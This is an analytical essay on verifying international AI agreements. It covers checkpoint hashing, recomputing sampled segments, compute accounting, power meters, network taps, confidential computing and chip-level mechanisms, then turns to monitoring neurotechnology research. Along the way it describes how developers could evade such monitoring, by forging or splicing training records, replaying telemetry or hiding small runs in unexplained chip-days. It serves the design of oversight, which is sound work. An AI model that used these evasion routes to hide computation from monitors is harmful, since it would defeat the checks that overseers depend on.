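The first step is for a developer to give notice before training a model. In a system that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes and considers technically feasible, the developer would notify its government or an international body, and the company supplying the computing power would check for this notice before granting access. This would work best for developers that rent their chips, because a developer with its own data centre would be checking for its own notice. The notice could state the size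 of the model, the amount of data, the number of chips and the dates, which the monitor could compare with later evidence.

During training, the company keeps a log and saves the model's complete state at regular intervals. This includes the weights and the running averages that the training algorithm uses to adjust them. If the company saves the state every hour for 100 days, it will have 2,400 copies. At 12 bytes per parameter, each copy takes up 3 terabytes, so all of them take up 7.2 petabytes. Storing them would cost about $324,000 at the 2024 price that Baker and colleagues cite, less than 3% of the cost of the run at Heim and Koessler's prices.

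The company can send the monitor a hash of each file instead of handing over the files immediately. A hash is a short fingerprint that ordinary software can already calculate from a file. Changing a single weight would change the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. This commits the company to its record, because the hashes would no longer match if it later swapped one saved state for another. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests beginning with self-reporting and cryptographic audit trails of this kind, since more sophisticated functions inside chips would take a few years to develop and install.

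### Recomputing a sample

A hash proves that a file has not changed, but the company could have committed to a false record from the start. To test the record, the monitor has a random sample of the hourly segments recomputed. She must choose the sample after receiving the hashes, because otherwise the company could do honest work on just the segments it expected her to check.

For each segment, a trusted cluster (a group of machines that both sides have secured) loads the state saved at the start of the hour, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the state saved at the end. One segment takes about 217 chip-days (the work of 217 chips for a day). Thirty segments would take about 6,500 chip-days, slightly more than 1% of the whole run, and a trusted cluster of 500 H100s could finish them in 13 days.

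If a tenth of the segments were false, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% were false, the chance would fall to 26%. The monitor would need to check about 300 segments to raise it to 95%, which would keep the same cluster busy for 130 days.

A forger could exploit this by joining genuine segments of different training runs, so that the record was false only at the joins. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend recomputing a few segments and also testing every segment in ways that take little compute, such as checking for sudden jumps in the weights.

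They also distinguish two conditions that a record must meet. It must be faithful, meaning that running the declared work gives the declared results, and unique, meaning that nobody could in practice have produced the record without doing that work. Recomputation mainly tests faithfulness. To help establish uniqueness, the monitor can require the initial weights and the order of the training data to be random in a way she can verify, which makes it much harder to construct a training history for a model that already exists. She can also check whether each saved state fits the most recent training data unusually well, as a model in training normally does.

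Researchers have tested these extra checks in only a few experiments, and Baker and colleagues accept that someone may find a forgery that passes them all. A random data order is also incompatible with some reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own data during training. This gap matters more as developers spend more of their compute on reinforcement learning.

The company's other work can go through similar checks. The trusted cluster can rerun a random sample of customers' prompts, or restart a physics simulation from a saved point. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing a prompt costs only about 0.01% as much as processing it, but keeping prompts raises privacy concerns, especially when they contain medical records or government secrets. The company could delete them after a few days, or large customers could keep their own logs.

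### Why two honest runs differ

Even if the company is honest, the recomputed weights may not match the saved ones exactly. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 up to 101.

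Real chips keep more digits, but they add up huge numbers of values, often in whatever order the results arrive. Small differences then carry over into the next training step and can grow. This is a reason to recompute short segments from saved states instead of repeating the whole run. The monitor also has to set a tolerance. If it is too tight, she will accuse honest developers, and if it is too loose, a dishonest one could hide a change within it.

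Baker and colleagues report that in some training experiments the random variation from hardware was small compared with the signs of cheating, but this is not yet strong evidence that the same holds for runs on thousands of chips. Developers can also remove the variation by using computing infrastructure that always performs the same operations in the same order, as Google did when it trained the first Gemini model. Doing this on Nvidia's chips can slow the work down.

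Exact matching is easier when a finished model is answering prompts. The company can record the random numbers the model used, rerun prompts in the same batches, and convert the weights to integers, which chips can add in any order without rounding errors. Baker and colleagues think this would require few resources. A trusted cluster that used a different make of chip would still have to copy the original rounding rules.

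### Adding up the chip-days

Recomputation can show that the declared run took place, but not that the company did nothing else, so the monitor also has to compare all the declared work with what the chips could have done. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. In 100 days, 10,000 chips provide a million chip-days. To find how many of these a declared job used, the monitor divides the job's operations by the number one chip performs in a day. An H100's peak is about $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations a day, but its utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the kind of work. The table shows the company's accounts at two plausible utilisation values for the training run, assuming the figures for other work have already been checked.

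| Use of the chips over 100 days | Chip-days at 40% utilisation | Chip-days at 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training run | 520,000 | 420,000 |
| Serving models to customers | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| Repairs and idle time | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Unexplained | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| Training that the unexplained chip-days could do | $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | $6.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |

In both columns, the unexplained time is too short for a hidden run of $10^{25}$ FLOP. But at 50% utilisation, two such data centres together would have enough unexplained time for one. The monitor therefore has to add up the unexplained time across all of a state's sites, and over more than 100 days.

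Baker and colleagues recommend assuming high utilisation, so that an unusually efficient developer cannot hide the time it saves. This leaves honest but less efficient companies with more chip time to explain. If the monitor assumes 50% and a company achieved 40%, the company has to explain another 100,000 chip-days. One remedy they suggest is to help such companies run their chips more efficiently, though a government might object to teaching a rival how to train models faster.

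Repeated work further complicates the accounts. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them later. Doing this for the whole model adds about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, raising the total from 6 to 8. The example run would then perform $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations instead of $1.8 \times 10^{25}$, without producing a better model.

A monitor who estimated operations from electricity use would find a third more than the notification accounted for. She could allow for recalculation, but a company that did not need the allowance would then have $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP available for other uses. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the ratio between the two counts. The parties could eliminate the gap by banning recalculation, but this would substantially reduce efficiency.

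A company might also run a job once but declare it twice, to account for chips that were doing something else. The monitor can search the log for identical or nearly identical jobs and require companies to reuse stored results so that duplicates are rare. But honest developers also repeat work, for example when a machine fails and training resumes from the last saved state, so the log should record every restart.

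### Meters and network taps

The accounts depend on knowing how long the chips were active, and the company's own figures may be false. An electricity meter on each server would provide an independent figure. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes meters that detect tampering and report existing chips' energy use and communication patterns. It adds that they cannot show what the chips are computing.

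Energy use is only a rough guide to the number of operations, because it also depends on the type of calculation, the temperature and the age of the chip. When Meta trained Llama 3, the speed of its chips varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. A detailed record of power use over time can be more informative, because training and serving a model tend to produce different patterns. It also exposes how busy a laboratory is and when.

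*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests how well training can be identified from readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use, recorded once a second. The program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy when the operator was acting in good faith, and it needed no access to the model or its data.

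If that accuracy applied equally to training and other work, and 10 of 1,000 jobs were hidden training runs, the program would flag nearly all 10 and wrongly flag about 18 others. More seriously, the operator controls the software that produces the readings, so a dishonest operator could forge them or replay old ones. The test therefore shows that the program can classify jobs, but not that rivals could use it to verify each other's claims.

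Separate sensors would be harder to falsify. Power meters are common, but Baker and colleagues say suitable versions still need to be designed and manufactured. They also think the distinction between training and serving is too coarse for most rules, partly because developers increasingly use one model's answers to train another. Scher and Thiergart expect classification to work better if the operator gives the monitor temporary access to its code, so that the monitor can learn what each declared job looks like from outside.

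Network taps, which copy data travelling between machines, have been proposed for this check but are not yet used for it. If the monitor could analyse a random sample of the copied data on trusted machines, she might be able to confirm which program ran and rule out other large jobs. But the data can include pieces of the model and customers' information, so a badly secured tap would be very useful for espionage. The traffic is also hard to store, because a connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. According to Baker and colleagues, working out from the traffic whether the chips ran only the declared code is an unsolved problem. Tapping every connection between chips would also require redesigned hardware.

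Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a simpler measure, limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. They give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow one to the outside. If such a group produced 100,000 tokens of text a second at 4 bytes each, and the outside link carried 10 megabytes a second, the text would use 4% of the link's capacity. But to take part in a larger training run for a 400-billion-weight model, the group might have to exchange 800 gigabytes at a time, which would take 22 hours over the same link. Working alone, 128 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about six years to perform $10^{25}$ FLOP.

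If a group of chips had limited bandwidth to the outside, inspectors could verify that it could not contribute efficiently to a large training run, while learning little more than the volume of its traffic. Scher and Thiergart think the limit would require only minor changes to existing technology, but inspectors would need access to check the cables. The chips could still generate training text for another model or run a dangerous model trained elsewhere.

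### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is a security feature in recent AI chips that lets two parties run a program on secret data without showing it to each other. For example, the company might supply its model and the monitor might supply test questions. Both would inspect the program beforehand, the chip would run it in a protected area, and a digital signature would confirm which program produced the result.

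In principle, this proves that a particular program ran on particular data, and only the agreed result leaves the chip. The feature already exists in chips from Nvidia. The UK AI Security Institute has used some versions of the technology to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

The guarantee depends on the chip's security. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that current versions would withstand every method available to a state. Baker and colleagues give several reasons for agreeing, including an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this type. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Breaking the protection could let an inspected state fake its results or a monitoring state steal the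 model.

Confidential computing also covers only the jobs run with it, so a signed statement about one training run does not show what the chip did at other times. Using it all the time could interfere with other checks, because it encrypts the traffic that a network tap would need to read.

### Functions built into or attached to chips

Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into or attached to a chip that report or limit its use, could provide a complete record. In one design that Baker and colleagues outline, each chip would run only approved system software, which would sign a certificate for every job, recording which code and data had produced which model. The software would also count the certificates so that the operator could not delete one without detection. Later tests on the certificates could stay confidential.

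If this worked, it would prove more than any meter could, because the evidence would come from inside the computation. A limited version that certifies how a model was produced is available as open-source software. The complete version is still a proposal, and nobody yet knows how to recognise weights and data that an operator has deliberately disguised.

Building the function into the chip also means relying on its designer and manufacturer. In an agreement between the United States and China, each side would have to worry about hidden functions in chips made by the other's companies. Inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips layer by layer, scan them with electron microscopes and compare them with the published design, but this would be slow and expensive. A flaw found later might be impossible to repair without replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing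 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Attaching a separate device to existing chips would avoid some of these problems. The best-known proposal is the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG. A secure processor would sit beside the AI chip, save snapshots of its memory and control which other chips it could connect to. Both would be inside an enclosure that could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. MIRI suggests the processor could be easier to make because it would have a simpler job than the AI chip.

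Some versions would go further and stop a chip from working unless it received permission. This would prevent violations as well as reveal them. It would also give whoever issued the permissions power over another country's computing. Baker and colleagues would limit that power by requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### A data centre that both sides trust

Recomputation needs a place where the monitor can run tests using the company's code, data and weights. The company might falsify the results if it owned the machines, and the monitor might keep copies of the company's files if she owned them.

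Baker and colleagues propose dividing control between the two sides. The monitor would supply and operate the computers so that she could trust the results. The inspected state would control the building, supervise the operators, search people as they left and block radio signals, perhaps with a metal enclosure around the room. The computers could then process a large amount of data while only a small, agreed answer left the building.

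A yes-or-no answer reveals very little, while one of a few kilobytes could give away a valuable algorithm. But a short answer makes an unexpected result hard to investigate, so the two sides might agree to release more information only when a test fails.

Such a site would prove whether the sampled segments were genuine and could also host tests of the finished model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists neutral data centres, jointly built and secured by the parties, as an option. The components are familiar, but a mutually trusted site for AI verification remains a proposal, and Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order". A government would have to send some of its most valuable files to a site that houses a rival's computers.

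### Two years or never

The three main reports on this subject are broadly optimistic. Baker and colleagues drew on published research and 18 expert interviews for their July 2025 working paper, which had not yet been peer reviewed. They conclude that states could eventually have six largely independent layers of verification. One would use functions inside chips, two would use network taps and physical sensors, and three would rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. They expect the technical layers to remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress. Their conclusions apply only to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months.

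Harack and colleagues, writing the same month, deliberately assumed difficult conditions: training across many small data centres would be nearly as efficient as training in one, better algorithms would rapidly reduce the compute needed, armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and a treaty might have to cover even that work. They still concluded that states could verify compliance with rules about computations in data centres after five years of serious effort, though not today. Their scheme would combine simple verification devices in each data centre with a jointly verified site for confidential calculations. They were much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons, which move around and which armies keep secret.

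Scher and Thiergart think verification of many agreements is likely to be feasible even if governments need it very soon, although they say most of the methods they describe need years of research. They explain that access can often replace technology. Verification could start almost immediately in a state that let inspectors count chips, install cameras and examine code, but it would have to wait for better tools if the state insisted on keeping its code secret.

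Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the groups overlap. Miles Brundage worked on both of the July 2025 reports, and Scher is one of Harack's co-authors. Baker, Brundage, Harack and Scher also all took part in a roundtable that the UN Scientific Advisory Board held for its June 2025 brief.

Even so, the UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus on whether hardware-enabled verification between states was feasible. The most optimistic experts thought it would reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic considered it impossible.

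Tens of millions of dollars might pay for developing a device, but probably not for installing it everywhere. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Two million sensors at $50 each would cost $100 million before installation. Research spending has been small even by the optimists' standards. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and a further $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware-enabled mechanisms after an announcement in 2025.

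The pessimists have a strong case against relying on a chip's own reports while the chip is in the hands of a state that wants to deceive. Attackers have repeatedly broken hardware security, and a state could spend far more than they did. The case is weaker against committed logs and recomputation on separate machines, because these methods do not require the inspected chips to be secure. They depend more on whether governments will grant access, which engineering cannot settle. Five years is a reasonable planning estimate for a system that both sides could trust, provided that someone pays for the work and outside experts try to break it.

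### What a perfect check would miss

If every check succeeded, the monitor would know that the company had trained the declared model on the declared data and had done no other large job, but she still might not know what the model was for. Baker and colleagues' methods can verify a rule only if the parties can express it as a measurable property of models, data or code. A ban on training with weapons data might meet that condition, but a ban on military models would be harder to check, because an army can use a general model that was never trained on military data, and may need only a small model for a narrow task.

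Verification would confirm that the model under test was the one the company had trained, but the tests might miss some of what the model could do. MIRI wrote in March 2026 that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

Small experiments could also escape notice. In the more favourable column of the company's accounts, 50,000 chip-days remained unexplained. Training a protein-design model such as ESM3, which took about $10^{24}$ FLOP, would need only 29,000 chip-days. Fine-tuning the company's new model for a forbidden purpose, at 1% of its original training compute, would take about 5,200. Researchers could also use the unexplained chip-days to test ideas for training the next model with less compute.

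Network taps and functions inside chips might eventually reveal such small jobs because they record the work itself, but they are among the methods furthest from ready. Power meters and compute accounting will always leave a margin of error, and better algorithms make that margin more dangerous. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, after two years the company's 50,000 unexplained chip-days would be enough for a model that takes about $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP today, which is more than the treaty's original threshold.

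## What neurotechnology research leaves behind

Monitors of AI research can at least start by counting chips. Neurotechnology laboratories use more varied equipment, and hospitals buy most of the same equipment for ordinary patients. Whether any of it could serve as a similar proxy depends on which capability the monitor is concerned about, because decoding speech from an implant and tracking a pilot's fatigue require quite different devices.

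### What researchers have shown, and what people fear

The main worries are that someone could infer people's mental states without consent, use neurotechnology in interrogation or surveillance, alter mood or behaviour, or augment soldiers. Geneva Academy's *Delivering Responsible Neurotechnologies Governance* (2026) treats the risk to mental autonomy as a matter of human dignity and democracy as well as privacy. The evidence that these uses are possible is much stronger for some than for others.

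Decoding works much better with surgical implants than without them. Mantegna, Jayalath and colleagues (2026), in *LibriBrain100*, cite word error rates below 5% for paralysed patients with implanted electrodes. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026) describes Brain2Qwerty v2, a Meta model that reconstructs what people type from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Its average word error rate was 39% after 10 hours of recording from each of nine people.

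Decoding accuracy depends heavily on the scanner. Levy, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Brain-to-Text Decoding* that the first version of Brain2Qwerty got 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG. Their analysis of the errors suggests that the decoder relies on brain activity involved in movement, so it could probably decode little from someone who refused to type.

Some published scores also overstate how much information decoders get from the brain. Researchers often cut a recording into windows that line up with each word, and a model can pick up clues from the timing alone. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) tested this by replacing the MEG signal with synthetic data that kept only the alignment. Brain2Qwerty's accuracy on individual characters fell from 34.9% to 6.8%, not far above the 3.45% expected by chance, so it had mostly used real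 brain signals. Word decoders relied more on timing, so a monitor who trusted their reported accuracy would overestimate them.

All these results came from cooperative people. Researchers have used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, to recover the gist of stories that volunteers heard or imagined, but the volunteers could defeat the decoder by deliberately thinking about something else. Reading detailed thoughts from an unwilling person remains conjecture.

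*Cognitive Sovereignty and the Neurosecurity Governance Gap* (Carter, 2026) argues that the algorithms that restore a patient's speech could also serve interrogation or surveillance, but gives no example of either use. Police have already used cruder methods, however. In 2008 an Indian court convicted a woman of murder partly on the basis of an EEG test that supposedly detected her memories of the crime, and in 2010 India's Supreme Court ruled that investigators needed a person's consent to use such tests. A state can therefore do harm with a device that doesn't work, and a monitor who looked only for accurate decoders would miss such a device.

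There is better evidence that devices can alter mood or behaviour. Deep brain stimulation sometimes makes patients impulsive as a side effect, and New Humanist's *The new age of the cyborg?* mentions trials of brain implants for depression. Researchers have gone much further in mice. The Sociable's *Dystopian mind-reading, brain control tech is not imminent* (2026) quotes the Stanford researcher Surya Ganguli, who says that scientists decoded what a mouse was seeing and then used lasers to make it hallucinate. Such experiments usually require genetically modifying neurons to respond to light. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review, which the article summarises, says that scientists understand the circuits of only a few areas of the human brain, and that mind reading and brain control are not imminent.

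Augmentation has the least supporting evidence. According to RAND's *Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), no BCI on the market has shown robust augmentation beyond normal human abilities under real-world conditions, despite marketing claims.

### Electrodes, scanners, monkeys and volunteers

The supply chain has no equivalent of Nvidia or TSMC. The European Brain Council's *Event highlights a European strategy for neurotechnology* reports that the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has compiled a market atlas of nearly 300 dedicated neurotechnology firms. Many suppliers of useful equipment are general medical companies. The numbers in this table are approximate because firms come and go and the categories overlap.

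| Physical trace | Suppliers | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted electrodes | Three large makers of deep brain stimulators outside China; dozens of BCI developers | Common for Parkinson's disease and epilepsy |
| Surgical robots for the brain | Several | Fairly common, for placing electrodes and taking biopsies |
| Neural recording systems | About ten for implants; dozens for EEG | EEG is routine in large hospitals |
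| MRI scanners | Three dominant makers and several smaller ones | Routine, with tens of thousands of scanners in use |
| MEG scanners | Fewer than ten | Rare, mainly for planning epilepsy surgery; perhaps 200 scanners in use |
| Laboratory monkeys | Breeders in a few countries, mostly in Asia | No medical use, but common in drug safety tests |

Implanted electrodes are the closest equivalent to AI chips, because they are specialised and few organisations can make them well. Fewer than 200 people worldwide have received a BCI implant, according to Reporter.gr's *Οι επενδυτές στρέφονται μαζικά στα εγκεφαλικά εμφυτεύματα που διαβάζουν τη σκέψη*, which summarises a Financial Times article. But surgeons have implanted deep brain stimulators, which also use electrodes, in well over 100,000 people, so a shipment of electrodes to a hospital would hardly be suspicious.

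Fabrication is not a bottleneck either. University cleanrooms can make thin-film electrodes with lithography equipment decades behind what AI chips require. Sealing the electronics to last for years inside the body is harder, but some experiments take only days. In a trial that lasted a few days, Jasaun Knight, an American quoted by Reporter.gr, controlled a computer with an implant that surgeons had fitted during an operation for brain cancer. To an outside observer, his hospital would have appeared only to be treating a cancer patient.

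The implant company Neuralink built its own surgical robot to insert threads too fine for a surgeon to handle. A monitor would learn a lot about a laboratory's plans from its purchase of a similar robot, but some implants don't require one. Neuralink's competitor Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film on the surface of the brain, and Synchron delivers its electrodes through a blood vessel. Conventional electrodes can be placed with robots that hospitals already own.

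Recording systems amplify and digitise the signals from electrodes. Anyone can buy an EEG amplifier, and hobbyists build their own. Systems that record from hundreds of implanted electrodes are more specialised, and their established makers include Blackrock Neurotech, Ripple Neuro and Plexon. Most of these companies' customers study animals, though, and a competent laboratory could build its own system from open-source designs.

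An MEG scanner is a stronger sign of interrogation research than an MRI scanner, mainly because far fewer MEG scanners are used for other purposes. If laboratories were using two of each for interrogation research, a monitor who picked a machine at random would have a 1% chance of finding one of them among 200 MEG scanners, but only a 0.004% chance among 50,000 MRI scanners. MEG scanners are also conspicuous to install. Mantegna and colleagues used a machine with 306 superconducting sensors, which need extreme cooling, inside a room shielded from outside magnetic fields. Newer sensors work without that cooling and fit into a helmet, although they still need shielding. As these sensors spread, MEG scanners will become more common, so finding one will be weaker evidence of interrogation research.

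Companies often test implants on monkeys before people, as Neuralink did. A site that kept monkeys, had an operating theatre and bought recording systems for implants would almost certainly be doing invasive brain research. The monitor still wouldn't know whether that research was meant to help paralysed people or to control people against their will. A programme that used headsets wouldn't need monkeys, so a monitor looking for these signs could miss it.

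Human volunteers are the hardest input to replace. An implant trial needs people willing to have brain surgery, a surgical team and long follow-up, so it has many witnesses. Non-invasive research needs far fewer people and much less commitment from them. The nine participants in the Brain2Qwerty v2 experiment gave 90 hours in total, and a military laboratory could easily get that much time from its own staff. A state could also use prisoners, so there would be no recruitment advertisements to find.

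For monitoring neurotechnology research, the closest equivalents to AI chips are MEG scanners and people with implants, because both are rare and each is necessary for some of the best decoding. Monitoring them would miss research that uses headsets, which may be the easiest devices to impose on a large number of people.

### The training compute of a brain decoder

Although brain decoders are machine learning models, a monitor could not detect their training in the same way as that of a large language model, because it uses too little computing power. *MEG-XL* (2026), for example, describes a model trained on about 300 hours of brain recordings from over 800 people, which researchers can then adapt to recognise words. Pre-training took about 12 GPU-hours, according to a comparison in *MEG-Mamba* (Gohil, Cho and colleagues, 2026). (A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour.) Mantegna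 and colleagues used the model to classify words. If fine-tuning it for such a task took another 20 hours on a single H100, the total would be about 32 GPU-hours.

The total is then 32 GPU-hours, or 115,200 seconds. If all of it ran on H100s at their peak rate of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, the training compute would be

$$115{,}200 \times 10^{15} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP is about 87,000 times higher.

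Even this estimate is probably much too high, because small models use only a fraction of a chip's capacity. Gohil and colleagues give enough detail about their own model, MEG-Mamba, to check this. It has 3.4 million parameters and trained on about 23.5 billion tokens, each representing one brain region's signal at one moment. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training took about $4.8 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. An H100 running at peak speed for the model's 22 GPU-hours would perform $7.9 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, roughly 165 times as much. A slower chip and some uncounted operations may explain part of the gap, but multiplying GPU-hours by peak speed, which requires no access to the model, clearly overestimates its training compute.

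Other projects used more computing power but stayed far below the threshold. *Cephalonauts One* (2026), which decodes speech from fMRI, used about 660 H100-hours, including preliminary runs, most of them spent preparing the scans. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used 876 H100-hours to compare seven EEG models on ten datasets. The largest figure that Gohil and colleagues list is an upper limit of 32,000 GPU-hours for Brain-OF, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that combines three kinds of brain recording.

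| Project | GPU-hours | FLOP if every chip were an H100 at peak speed | How many times below $10^{25}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEG-XL with word decoding | 32 (20 of them assumed) | $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 87,000 |
| *Cephalonauts One*, whole project | 660 | $2.4 \times 10^{21}$ | 4,200 |
| *Beyond Accuracy*, whole comparison | 876 | $3.2 \times 10^{21}$ | 3,200 |
| Brain-OF | Up to 32,000 | $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ | 87 |

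Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because a limit low enough to catch MEG-XL would apply to anyone who runs a single A100 for a few days. Compute accounting would also miss it, because the 50,000 chip-days left unexplained in the earlier data centre example would be enough to train the MEG-XL word decoder 37,500 times.

Training compute is also a weak indicator of how well a decoder works. Gohil and colleagues cite recent benchmarks in which large EEG models did not reliably beat small specialist ones. MEG-Mamba produced more realistic brain signals than an earlier model that took 18 times as many GPU-hours.

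Counting training compute would also require deciding whether to include borrowed models. If a laboratory used Llama 3.1 405B to choose the most plausible sentence and the rules counted that model's training, the decoder's total would be $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, well above the EU's threshold, even though the laboratory had trained only a small network and downloaded the rest.

A shortage of recordings limits progress more than a shortage of chips does. Mantegna and colleagues scanned one person for about 80 hours because data from a single brain improves decoding more than the same amount spread over many. They also recorded about 40 minutes from each of 32 other people, and found that fine-tuning a pre-trained model could make up for much of the difference in data. If fine-tuning continues to improve, an operator will need less time with each new person, which will weaken one of the practical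 obstacles to misuse.

Many recordings are already public, including those of Mantegna and colleagues. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (Shukla, Torres and colleagues, 2025) lists 23 EEG datasets, 15 of them openly available, but finds that EEG decoders generalise poorly from one person to another. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) announced the release of the full training code for both versions of Brain2Qwerty, and a Spanish partner released the data for the first version. Finished models can be small enough to email. The encoder in *BrainCodes* (2026), an EEG model trained on a cluster of four GPUs, is a 7.19-megabyte file.

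A laboratory could therefore develop a decoder without owning a scanner or recruiting anyone. But using an MEG decoder on a particular person requires putting that person in an MEG scanner. For a monitor, the scanner is better evidence of where people might use a decoder than of where they developed it. The opposite is true in AI, where large clusters reveal training and a copied model can run almost anywhere.

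### Headphones for the Air Force

Wearable devices are even harder to monitor. Neurable, an American start-up, sells $500 headphones with EEG sensors woven into the fabric. An algorithm compares the wearer's brain waves with patterns learned from people doing tasks with and without distractions. When the wearer's attention seems to be flagging, an app suggests a break.

Military Times reports that Neurable has a $1.2 million project with the US Air Force to build a similar monitor for service members. The researchers will measure people's brain waves during mental tasks, for example with and without enough sleep, and look for activity associated with good or poor performance. The device will then alert wearers to changes so they can learn to adjust. Neurable's co-founder, Adam Molnar, says the sensors will go into hearing protectors or helmets, and expects development to finish within two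 years.

An inspector comparing the two products would find much the same sensors and the same general kind of algorithm. The helmet would look military, but soldiers could wear the headphones instead. Medical devices would add to the confusion, since the medical and consumer markets use similar underlying technology, according to ICT&health's *Neurotech may heal mental illness, yet raises risks*. By Vaynman and Volpe's criteria, the military and civilian versions are about as hard to distinguish as they can be, and converting the civilian version for military use takes almost no time.

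Sales figures would not help much either. If the Air Force spent the entire $1.2 million on headphones at the retail price, it would get 2,400 pairs, which could easily go unnoticed among ordinary consumer sales. The recordings would be of little use on their own because, according to William Aue of the Air Force Research Laboratory, they are hard to interpret without the algorithms that process them.

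How an organisation treats the wearer determines whether a fatigue alarm is helpful or a tool of control. James Giordano of the US National Defense University, speaking for himself, warned that enforced use could become a basis for "behavioral control". He wants service members to be able to opt out without penalty. Molnar replies that the feedback is meant to inform users, not to enforce conformity. Both could be right about the same headset, depending on whether a commander sees the readings and whether a pilot who refuses to wear it can still fly.

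An outside body could learn about this project because the company and the Air Force discussed it with a journalist. It would need orders, personnel rules or testimony from wearers to detect compulsory use, and a more secretive army would publish none of these. Carter places neurotechnology as a whole in the "dead zone". That seems too pessimistic for implants, because so few people receive them that a monitor could count the recipients.

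### Looking for signs of augmentation

RAND's report on augmentation, written with CFG and published by CFG in October 2026, is meant to help policymakers notice when BCIs start to extend human abilities. Its framework distinguishes augmentation from treatment, rehabilitation and optimisation. It also identifies technical features that may enable augmentation, and signals that could help policymakers detect or anticipate it.

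If a device were on sale, an outside body could buy one and check some of its technical features without entering a laboratory, such as how many channels it records, whether it stimulates the brain as well as reading it, and how quickly it responds. These features would show only what might be possible, since more electrodes could mean better treatment for a paralysed patient or an attempt to enhance a healthy soldier.

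Performance is more direct evidence, but the monitor would need to know who was using the device. An implant that produced 60 words a minute would be an excellent treatment for a paralysed person but would slow down a healthy speaker, who manages about 150. Showing augmentation would require testing healthy people with and without the device and comparing the results with the normal human range. A company would probably publish such a result to attract customers, while an army would have good reason to keep it secret.

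Brain implants in healthy people would be a particularly strong sign, because there are few innocent reasons for them. In *The mind becomes readable*, Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, cites a 2024 YouGov survey in which only one in five people, and 11% of Americans, would consider a brain implant. He uses the figures to argue that everyday devices will have to be non-invasive. If he is right, most augmentation will happen through headsets, and implants in healthy people will be rare. A monitor would also need medical records or a source in the hospital to know that an implant patient had been healthy.

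The conditions of use are easier to observe from outside. RAND finds that the challenges of governing augmentative BCIs depend mainly on how and where people use them, the expectations this creates, and how adoption distributes risk, control and opportunity, and less on whether an application strictly counts as augmentation. A monitor could look for employers that require headsets, military contracts that specify cognitive performance, or athletes who feel they must use a device to compete. Most of this evidence appears after adoption has begun, so it would be more useful for rules about coercion than for early warning of a new capability.

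The report's nine recommendations include monitoring technology development and regulating by use case as well as by technology. Regulating by use case may be more practical for an international body. Violations of a rule against compulsory brain monitoring at work would leave paperwork and people who could complain, whereas checking compliance with a limit on decoding accuracy would require tests that no outsider has the right to conduct.

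### Drugs have an inspectorate

Chemicals that act on the brain, unlike devices, already fall under an international inspectorate. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose definition of toxic chemicals includes any that cause "temporary incapacitation" through their action on living processes. A drug that sedates or confuses people is therefore a chemical weapon if a state makes it for a prohibited purpose, even if hospitals also use it.

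The Convention permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and governments long disagreed about how far this exception went. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. In December 2021 the Convention's members decided by vote that the exception does not cover aerosol use of chemicals that act on the central nervous system.

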